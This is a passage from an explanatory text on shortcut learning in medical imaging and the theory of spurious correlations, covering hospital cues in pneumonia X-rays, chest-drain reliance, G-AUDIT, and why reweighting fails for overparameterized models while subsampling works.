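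The best-known evidence of this problem comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

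A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. The hospital is a strong cue there because, in nearly three-quarters of the pairs that determine the AUC, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH.

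Stratifying by hospital removes those pairs. The same network then had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained on data from just one hospital had AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH when tested at the hospital they were trained on, so pooling the data had not made the network noticeably better at telling apart two patients from the same hospital.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But covering the token would have done little to hide the source, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

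These results don't show whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the shortcut, because the hospitals also differ in other ways. To test this, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
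|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that the imbalance made the network *worse* in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

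The problem persists even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department), so the type of machine was a cue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the differences between the files only when they inspected the images by hand.

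### Pneumothorax models that relied on the treatment

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be a faint line.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the same NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them.

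| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall figure mostly reflects performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

The gap alone doesn't show that the network used the drain, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may be larger and so easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two datasets, its models were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even among patients without a pneumothorax, where size can't explain the difference.

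The labels may have encouraged the shortcut. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), software extracted the NIH labels from written radiology reports, and some images taken after treatment still have positive labels. If the lung has expanded again but the image is still labelled "pneumothorax", training on that image rewards the model for relying on the drain, as with the mislabelled sparrow in Waterbirds.

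Having a radiologist look through errors takes time, and the radiologist could miss a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which clustered the positive test images by the network's internal features and compared the clusters with the most and fewest errors. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the cluster with the most errors and 84% in the cluster with the fewest, so a person comparing them would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The same method did not separate the important subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

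### G-AUDIT and the skin-cancer example

All these tests begin with a trained model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT to look for likely shortcuts in the data before anyone trains one. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, score each recorded attribute $A$ on two scales:

$$\text{utility} = I(A; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A), \qquad \text{detectability} = I(A; \hat{A})$$

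Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. *Detectability* is how much information about the attribute is in $\hat{A}$, a network's prediction of it from the image alone. The method adjusts both for agreement by chance. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both, since a network can't use a cue it can't detect in the image, and a cue unrelated to the label doesn't help it predict the label.

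The steps for images of skin lesions are:

1. Calculate the utility of every attribute from the records. This takes no training.
2. Divide the images into parts. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the attribute, use it on the part left out, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
3. Do this separately for malignant and benign lesions, and combine the predictions to calculate detectability.
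4. Rank the attributes by both scores and ask medical experts about the highest.

Step 3 uses only malignant images to prevent a false alarm. If rulers appeared mostly beside malignant lesions, a network could predict the presence of a ruler by detecting the cancer. When every image is malignant, it has to detect some trace of the ruler itself.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) reports an example from the G-AUDIT team in which a dataset combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The clinics use cameras of different quality, and the cancer clinic often includes a ruler to track a tumour's growth. A network trained on these pictures can associate both the ruler and the camera with cancer, then fail on a smartphone picture that has no ruler. The article also describes a network that had learned to associate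 clinicians' skin markings with malignancy and gave 40% more false positives when markings were present.

Drenkow and colleagues could not test for rulers because the dataset they audited, ISIC 2019, doesn't record them. They did have each image's size and year, which can stand in for the camera and the clinic. The audit of its 25,331 images left out any with missing records and gave these scores:

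| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, yet a network could still predict each image's original height. The images must therefore contain other traces of the equipment or of how they were processed.

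On a scale where a perfect cue scores 1, a utility of 0.05 is roughly what a yes-or-no attribute would score if it agreed with the label 63% of the time in evenly split data. To find out how much harm such a weak cue could do, the researchers added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the label. They then tested the trained networks on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities found in ISIC 2019, the AUC fell by about 0.2. In real clinics, a cue would hardly ever be wrong in every image, so this drop is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

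*Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, tested the audit with artificial marks. Across hundreds of trained models, the audit reliably identified the marks that caused bias, including some that were nearly invisible. This is good evidence that the method works for attributes on its list. Like stratified testing, however, it cannot detect bias from an attribute that nobody recorded, such as a ruler in the image.

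The scores also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign. A feature that is causally relevant to the disease will also have high utility and high detectability, and Drenkow and colleagues say that experts still have to make that judgement. Low utility also doesn't mean that a model is equally accurate for all groups. Skin colour scored zero for utility, but a network could still be less accurate on dark skin if its training data included few examples.

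### When a cue helps and when it harms patients

A clear photograph of a gull is enough to identify it as a seabird, so the lake behind it adds almost no information. Medical images are often more ambiguous. Pneumonia can look like other conditions, and Zech and colleagues note that an X-ray can't establish the diagnosis unless the patient also has suitable symptoms.

Suppose that a faint shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At the recorded rates of pneumonia, a patient with this shadow would have a 61% chance of having the disease at Mount Sinai and a 3.5% chance at NIH. A network that ignored the hospital would give both patients the same score and make more mistakes on average. Knowing the hospital improves predictions more when the image gives less information about the disease. The next section calculates when the best average predictor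 uses such a cue.

Some of this information reflects how X-rays were labeled more than the patients' condition. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. A network that adjusts its predictions for the hospital is therefore partly adjusting for differences in labeling.

Relying on a cue is easiest to defend when the correlation holds where people will use the model and a further test will catch its mistakes. In the invented BRAF example, a company looking for patients for a drug trial could test only the 150 whom the model flags. It would find mutations in 60 of them, or 40%, compared with 10% if it tested patients at random. It wouldn't matter that the model had only detected MSI. The University of Warwick accepts such uses, including drug development, triage and supplementary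 decision support.

Using the same model in place of a molecular test would be harmful, because it would wrongly identify 90 patients as having the mutation and miss 40 who have it and might benefit from a drug. These 130 patients make up the two minority groups.

A model may also fail at another hospital because the cue is more or less common there. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, the share of tumours with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% across groups of patients. Testing at other hospitals would expose a cue that stops working, but not necessarily the problem with chest drains. Doctors everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax, so a model that detects drains could score well at every hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without one.

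A cue's usefulness for diagnosis depends partly on when it appears. Age comes before the disease and can help predict it, whereas a drain is inserted after the diagnosis and reveals only what a doctor has already concluded. A portable X-ray machine falls between the two. Staff use it for patients who are too ill to move, so its use may be a real sign of pneumonia, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows how ill the patient is.

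A doctor could also count such information twice. Suppose a model's score is high partly because the X-ray came from a ward with many pneumonia cases. A doctor who assumes the score reflects only the lungs, and then raises the estimate because of the ward, will overestimate the risk. Entering the ward or the local disease rate separately would avoid this, provided the image model doesn't also use them. The doctor could then see how much each contributes, and a new hospital could replace the old rate with its own.

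## A synthetic model in which the core feature is noisier

In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues used artificial data to explain why their reweighted models did worse on the worst group as the models got larger, as happened with CelebA. Artificial data let them control how hard the core feature is to recognize, which a researcher can't do by pasting a gull onto different backgrounds. Their explanation requires the spurious feature to be a less noisy sign of its attribute than the core feature is of the label.

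### How the data are made

Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, and both are either $+1$ or $-1$. The two agree in a fraction $p_{\text{maj}}$ of the training examples, called the *majority fraction*. The input is a list of $2d$ numbers, half of them core and half spurious:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I_d), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I_d)$$

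In words, each core number is the label plus a random error, and each spurious number is the attribute plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ or $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. The *spurious-core information ratio* compares the two:

$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

A high ratio means that the spurious feature is the cleaner signal.

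The default setup has 3,000 training points, $d = 100$ and $p_{\text{maj}} = 0.9$, so each majority group has 1,350 points and each minority group has 150. The core variance is 100 and the spurious variance is 1, a ratio of 100. At this noise level, the sign of a single core number matches the label only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the sign of a single spurious number matches the attribute 84% of the time.

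As with Waterbirds, the classifier is a reweighted logistic regression on random combinations of the inputs, with essentially no penalty on large weights. Using more combinations makes the model larger.

### What the simulations found

The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training points. As the models grew, average error fell, but worst-group error levelled off at about 55%. The large models made no training errors and did very well on new majority examples, but did badly on new minority ones. The small model had low error in all four groups. Since the groups differ only in whether $a$ agrees with $y$, the large models must have been using the spurious feature and memorizing the exceptions.

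To check this, the researchers removed the spurious signal by centring the spurious numbers on zero regardless of the attribute. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error.

They also varied each parameter of the data. Raising the majority fraction increased worst-group error in models of every size and made increasing model size more harmful. When the four groups were the same size, the large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones.

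The researchers varied the information ratio by changing the spurious noise and keeping the core noise fixed, so the best achievable worst-group error stayed the same. This hardly affected the small models. The large models relied more on the spurious feature as it became less noisy, but they had higher worst-group error than the small ones only when the ratio was 1 or above. Average error fell as model size increased at every setting tried.

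Without reweighting, worst-group error stayed above 48% at every size, and a model with 9,000 random combinations had the lowest average error, 9.0%. As on CelebA, a strong penalty on large weights helped the large reweighted models, but a small model still had the lowest worst-group error. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the large models seemed to do better than the small ones.

### The best possible predictor at the default settings

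The data are simple enough that one can work out by hand how well any predictor could do. The figures in this part come from the formulas above, not from the simulations.

The average of the 100 core numbers, $c$, contains all their information about the label. It is centred on the label, and averaging divides the variance by 100, leaving a variance of 1. A predictor that uses the sign of $c$ errs when the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time in every group. The average of the spurious numbers has a variance of 0.01, so it reveals the attribute with almost no error. A predictor that uses only the attribute misclassifies every minority example and no majority examples, so its average error is 10%.

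The best average predictor combines the two. Writing $s^2$ for the variance of $c$, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label as

$$\log \frac{P(y = 1 \mid x)}{P(y = -1 \mid x)} = \frac{2c}{s^2} + a \log \frac{p_{\text{maj}}}{1 - p_{\text{maj}}}$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $p_{\text{maj}} = 0.9$, this is $2c + 2.2a$, so the predictor predicts $+1$ whenever $c$ is above $-1.1a$. For examples labelled $+1$, $c$ is centred on 1. In the majority group the threshold is $-1.1$, and $c$ falls below it only 1.8% of the time. In the minority group the threshold is $+1.1$, slightly above the centre, so the predictor is wrong more than half the time.

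| Predictor | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious attribute alone | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Best average predictor | 1.8% | 54% | 7.0% |

The predictor with the lowest possible average error still misclassifies 54% of minority-group examples, so no amount of data or better training would fix these errors as long as the goal is low average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on new data from the same source.

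If every group has equal weight, the attribute is no longer evidence about the label, so the second term of the formula becomes $a \log 1 = 0$. The best predictor then uses the core feature alone. Its error, averaged equally over the four groups, is 15.9%, compared with about 28% for the predictor that combines both features. Reweighting is meant to move training toward this core-only predictor.

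The best average predictor relies more on the attribute when the core feature is noisier. In the next table, the majority fraction stays at 0.9 and only the core noise changes.

| Variance of each core number | Core alone, every group | Best average predictor, minority groups | Best average predictor, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 54% | 7.0% |
| 400 | 30.9% | 96% | 9.9% |

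At the lowest noise level, the attribute decides the prediction only in the few cases where the core feature leaves doubt. The prediction depends almost entirely on the attribute at the highest noise level. The minority error exceeds one half when $s^2 \log\frac{p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}}$ is greater than 2, which at the default noise level means a majority fraction above 88%. The pneumonia models were in this situation, because a faint shadow left a lot of doubt and the models used the hospital to resolve some of it.

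### Counting the points to memorize

That calculation explains why ordinary training does poorly on the minority, but the simulated models were trained with reweighting. For reweighted training, Sagawa and colleagues propose that a large model tends toward the solution that memorizes the fewest points.

At the default settings, a model has less to memorize if it uses the spurious feature than if it uses the core feature. With the spurious feature, it has to memorize the 300 minority points. With the core feature, it has to memorize every point whose core noise is large enough to mislead it. The researchers call these points outliers in their slides, and there should be about 476 of them (15.9% of 3,000), spread over all four groups.

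The count also roughly predicts when this preference should reverse. With the default noise, the core feature misclassifies fewer examples than the spurious one once the minority exceeds 15.9% of the data. With the default majority fraction, the spurious feature misclassifies fewer only if the information ratio is above about 2.1, because a noisier spurious feature would also misclassify some of the majority. Both thresholds agree in direction with the simulations, in which increasing the model's size did harm only when the majority fraction and the ratio were both high enough.

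However, the count compares two extremes, and a model can use both features. The predictor with the best average accuracy uses both and would misclassify only about 210 of the 3,000 points, 48 from the majority and 162 from the minority. If large models minimize memorization, they should learn something close to it. Its 54% error on the minority groups is also near the 55% at which the simulated models levelled off, whereas a model that used only the spurious feature would misclassify nearly all minority points.

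There is some evidence that real networks memorize in this way. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified a small set of neurons in deep networks that strongly affected accuracy on minority training examples but barely affected accuracy on the majority. This supports the idea that networks store the exceptions separately, but it doesn't test whether training favors the features that leave the fewest exceptions to memorize.

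### A linear version with noise coordinates

Random combinations are hard to analyse, so Sagawa and colleagues prove their result for a simpler model that makes memorization explicit. The core and spurious features are now one number each, and the input also has $N$ coordinates of pure noise:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

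The single core number stands for the average $c$, so the default settings correspond to variances of 1 and 0.01. In a brief comparison, the researchers found that large models of both kinds behaved alike, but very small ones did not, because a few random combinations can't represent the core feature well.

The classifier is linear, with weights $w_{\text{core}}$, $w_{\text{spu}}$ and $w_{\text{noise}}$. The noise coordinates contain no information about the label, but if there are enough of them, the classifier can use them to memorize training points. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and here each has a squared length close to $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of one training point's noise vector to $w_{\text{noise}}$ therefore changes that point's score by about $\alpha\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and leaves all other scores almost unchanged.

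Memorizing makes the weights longer. To raise one point's margin by an amount $t$, the classifier needs $\alpha = t/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ in size, which adds $t^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared length of $w$. A large classifier trained by logistic regression ends up pointing in the direction of the max-margin classifier (for reasons explained below), which is the separator with the smallest $\lVert w \rVert$ among those that give every point a margin of at least 1. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, the quantity to minimize would be

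$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w_{\text{core}}\, x_{\text{core},i} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x_{\text{spu},i})\big)^2$$

Each term in the sum is the penalty for making up one point's shortfall. The formula simplifies the proof, but it shows that every training point counts once, whatever its group. Fitting every training point therefore amounts to choosing the two useful weights by an unweighted average over the training data, as ordinary training would. The memorized part does not help on a new example, because the new noise vector is perpendicular to all the stored ones.

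Minimizing this formula numerically at the default settings gives $w_{\text{core}} \approx 0.56$ and $w_{\text{spu}} \approx 0.68$. A classifier with these weights would misclassify about 58% of new minority examples and 7% of all new examples. These error rates are close to those of both the best average predictor and the simulated plateau.

### What each feature costs

The paper's first two propositions compare the two extremes, separators that ignore the core feature and separators that ignore the spurious one.

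**Proposition 1** shows that a separator with $w_{\text{core}} = 0$ can have a small norm. For constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, there is one with

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority points. The proof builds it by setting $w_{\text{spu}} = 1.3125$. The spurious noise is so small that, with high probability, every spurious number lies within 0.2 of its attribute. Every majority point then has a margin of at least $0.8 \times 1.3125 = 1.05$ and needs no memorization. A minority point's margin could be as low as $-1.2 \times 1.3125 = -1.575$, so the classifier has to raise it by up to 2.575. The proof raises each one by 2.61 to leave some slack, at a cost of $2.61^2 \approx 6.8$ per minority point, divided by $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

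**Proposition 2** shows that a separator with $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$ can't have a small norm. All such separators satisfy

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

for some constant $\gamma_3 > 0$, where $n$ counts *all* the training points. Whatever the value of $w_{\text{core}}$, the core noise puts a fixed share of points on the wrong side of the boundary. That share is at least $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{\text{core}})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It equals 15.9% when $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$. The classifier has to raise the margin of each of those points by more than 1, so the total cost grows with the whole dataset.

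Ignoring the small fixed term and the corrections for imperfectly perpendicular vectors, the separator that uses the spurious feature is guaranteed to have the smaller norm when $6.8\,n_{\text{min}}$ is less than $0.159\,n$, that is, when the minority is below about 2.3% of the data. These bounds are loose, though. In the simplified formula at the default settings, with a minority of 10%, the smallest squared norm per training point is about 0.36 using only the spurious feature, about 0.46 using only the core feature, and 0.22 using both.

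### Theorem 1

The theorem covers all separators, including mixtures. It has one part for large models and one for a small model. For large models, it requires:

| Quantity | Theorem's condition | Default simulation, linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority fraction | At least $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ | 0.9 |
| Core variance | At least 1 | 1 |
| Spurious variance | At most $\frac{1}{16 \log(100\, n_{\text{maj}})}$ | 0.01 (limit 0.005) |
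| Noise variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ | At most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$ | 1 (limit 0.0075) |
| Minority points | At least 100 | 300 |

Here $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority points. Under these conditions, once $N$ is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least $2/3$ with high probability. For the small model, with no noise coordinates ($N = 0$), reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below $1/4$. This second result is for the limit of infinitely many training points, with a majority fraction of exactly $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, a core variance of 1 and a spurious variance of 0.

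The argument for large models goes in three steps, given here with a core variance of 1 and without the small corrections:

1. The minimum-norm separator can't cost more than the one in Proposition 1, which is about $6.8\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Raising a majority point's margin by 0.9 or more costs at least $0.81/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. The classifier can therefore afford to do this for at most 8.4 majority points per minority point. With at least 2,000 majority points per minority point, that is under 0.5% of the majority.
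2. The other 99.5% of majority points have to get a margin of at least 0.1 from the core and spurious features themselves. Core noise varies from point to point, so the combined push $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ must be at least about 2.5 times $w_{\text{core}}$ to withstand it. It follows that $w_{\text{spu}}$ is at least 1.5 times $w_{\text{core}}$.
3. On a new minority example, the spurious feature pushes the other way. The classifier is right only if the core noise happens to favour the correct label by more than half a standard deviation, which has a probability of 31%. The error is therefore about 69%, and the corrections bring the guaranteed figure down to $2/3$.

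(If $w_{\text{core}}$ is negative, minority examples fare even worse.)

The small model can't memorize, so relying on the spurious feature would leave it with large losses on the minority points, which reweighting makes expensive. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the weights that minimize the reweighted loss are

$$w^* = \left[\frac{2}{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}},\; 0\right]$$

This is the core-only predictor from the hand calculation, which has an error of 15.9%. The bound of $1/4$ is higher to allow for errors in estimating the weights. These errors grow as the minority gets rarer, because the estimates then depend strongly on a few heavily weighted points.

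The theorem for large models assumes extreme values. It needs at least 2,000 majority points for each minority point, whereas Waterbirds has about 19. It also needs at least 100 minority points, and therefore 200,000 majority points, which means the information ratio must be at least 269. The number of noise coordinates is even further from practice, because the proof assumes that noise vectors are perpendicular to within one part in $n^6$. The overlap between random vectors shrinks only with the square root of $N$, so this takes roughly $n^{12}$ coordinates, or more than $10^{63}$ for the smallest dataset that the theorem allows.

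The default simulation does not meet three of the five conditions and still shows the failure, so the constants probably reflect what was convenient for the proof more than a real threshold. But the theorem can't be used to predict results on a dataset like Waterbirds. It proves that the mechanism can produce an error above one half, and the simulations are evidence that it also does so under milder conditions.

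### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting clearly affects the small model but has no effect on the large one. This difference comes from how logistic regression behaves on separable data, not from noise. Data is separable if some linear classifier can fit it without error.

The logistic loss on a point with a large margin $m$ is about $e^{-m}$, which is never zero. After the classifier has fitted every point, training can still reduce the loss by making all the weights larger. The largest remaining losses come from the points with the smallest margins, so training turns the classifier toward the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the classifier converges to this direction, though very slowly.

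Now give a point a weight $v$. Its loss becomes

$$v\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log v)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\log v$ from the margin. At the default settings, a minority point weighs nine times as much as a majority point, and $\log 9$ is about 2.2. This matters a great deal when margins are around 2, but hardly at all when they have grown to 200.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler explanation. Giving a point a weight of nine is the same as including nine copies of it. The copies all lie in the same place, so they don't change which points are closest to the boundary, and the max-margin classifier stays the same.

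Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* for any positive weights within fixed limits. The weights affect how quickly training approaches the max-margin direction but not the direction itself. If no classifier can separate the data, some loss remains, and the weights help determine which examples it falls on. That is why the small models in the simulations responded to reweighting.

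Convergence is so slow that the limit may not describe a network trained in practice. According to Xu and colleagues, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the distance reached at step 1,000 would take until about step one million. Reweighting can therefore help a large model if training stops early. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that, as expected, reweighting methods sometimes lost worst-group accuracy over long training in real networks, while subsampling preserved it better. Penalizing large weights also restores the effect of reweighting, since it keeps the margins from growing without limit.

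Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the failure of reweighting to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the model. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls like $1/m^k$, where $m$ is the margin. A weight $v$ then has the same effect as dividing the margin by $v^{1/k}$, which doesn't fade as margins grow. In a setting with one common and one rare class, they prove that the max-margin classifier's error on balanced test data is at least $1/8$, while the new loss brings the error toward zero as the data grow. The weights that achieve this are about the cube of the imbalance, so a class ten times rarer would get a weight of around 1,000. In their experiments with neural networks, which included CelebA, the new loss consistently did better than the usual one when both were reweighted. Overparameterization therefore makes reweighting useless in combination with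 the usual loss and long training, but not on its own.

### Why subsampling still works

Unlike reweighting, subsampling removes points, so it can change the max-margin classifier. At the default settings, it leaves 150 points in each group, or 600 in all. A model that used the spurious feature would still have to memorize 300 of them, but a model that used the core feature would now have to memorize only about 95. In the simplified formula, balanced groups make the best value of $w_{\text{spu}}$ zero, and the error in every group becomes 15.9%. In the simulations, too, larger models had *lower* worst-group error after subsampling.

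The points that subsampling discards contain information about the core feature. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) therefore recommends reweighting for small models, where it works and makes better use of the data, and subsampling for large models, where reweighting may not work as intended.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains subsampling differently, through the most extreme points in each group. The max-margin boundary depends on the points nearest to it, and a larger group usually contains points farther from its centre. With normal noise, for example, the most extreme of 1,350 points lies about 3.3 standard deviations from the centre in a given direction, compared with about 2.6 for 150 points. The larger groups therefore extend farther and skew the boundary. Subsampling removes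 this skew by cutting every group to the same size.

In this explanation, the benefit of subsampling depends on the tails of the noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling helps when the noise is Gaussian but makes no difference when it is uniform, because even a small sample from a uniform distribution nearly reaches its edges. So discarding data doesn't always help, even for max-margin classifiers. In both explanations, the number of majority points matters only because each point adds its own noise, so duplicating points already in the data would change nothing.

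### Where the argument needs the noise assumption

The result about reweighting needs only separable data. The argument that a large model will prefer the spurious feature needs much more.

Proposition 1 requires a spurious feature with little noise. If that noise were large, a separator relying on the feature would also have to memorize many majority points. Proposition 2 requires a noisy core feature, and it weakens quickly as the core noise falls. At least 15.9% of points are on the wrong side when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 2.3% at 0.5 and about 0.003% at 0.25. If the core feature were fully predictive, there would be nothing to memorize and the lower bound would disappear.

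The last step of the theorem weakens in the same way. Without the small corrections, it guarantees a minority error of $\Phi(2.5 - 2/\sigma_{\text{core}})$, which is 69% at a standard deviation of 1, 50% at 0.8 and only 7% at 0.5. This doesn't mean that a large model would do well with a clean core feature, since a proof that no longer applies leaves the question open. (Models can fail without any noise in the core feature, for reasons that the next section covers.)

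The best average predictor relies on the spurious feature under a weaker condition. The core feature must be somewhat noisy, but the spurious feature can be even noisier and still get some weight, because it still carries some information about the label. A core feature that leaves real doubt about the label is therefore enough to explain *some* reliance on a spurious feature under ordinary training. To explain why a model misclassifies most of the minority, the spurious feature must be cleaner than the core feature or the minority must be very small, and usually both.

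Sagawa and colleagues point out that their data are simpler than photographs in several ways. Their groups differ only in the label and the attribute, while real groups can also differ in other ways, such as how many labels are wrong. In the synthetic data, how hard each feature is to read depends only on its variance. In a real image, the label may be a more complicated function of the input than the attribute is, and training may favour simple functions over complicated ones.

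They also say that the noise assumption "need not always apply". As an alternative, they suggest that an accurate classifier based on the core feature might exist but require large weights. Training would then avoid it because of its complexity, even if the core feature had little or no noise.

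## Synthetic models in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly

The Gaussian noise model gives no reason to expect a failure when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. But networks fail on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though the bird or the hair is usually enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) raise this objection in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* and conclude that noise in the core feature can't be the whole explanation.

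The first experiment reproduced the failure in a simple setting. A linear classifier had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. It received each digit as a list of random features, long enough for a linear rule to separate the two classes without error, plus one extra number that was either $+B$ or $-B$. The sign of this number agreed with the label in at least half of the training examples and in none of the test examples. As the agreement in training rose from 50% to 100%, the test accuracy of the max-margin classifier fell steadily, although the digit features alone were enough to classify every training example correctly.

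To rule out easy explanations, the researchers restrict themselves to tasks that meet five constraints:

1. The core feature predicts the label without error.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in training and in use, so the test animals are no harder to recognize.
3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature.
4. In training, the spurious feature is a single number with two possible values, like grass and sand.
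5. The core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input.

Breaking any one of these can cause a failure. Without the fourth, for example, a dataset could contain a thousand independent spurious features that each agree with the label 60% of the time. A majority vote among them would almost never be wrong in training, so together they would predict the label almost as well as the core feature.

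### Four points

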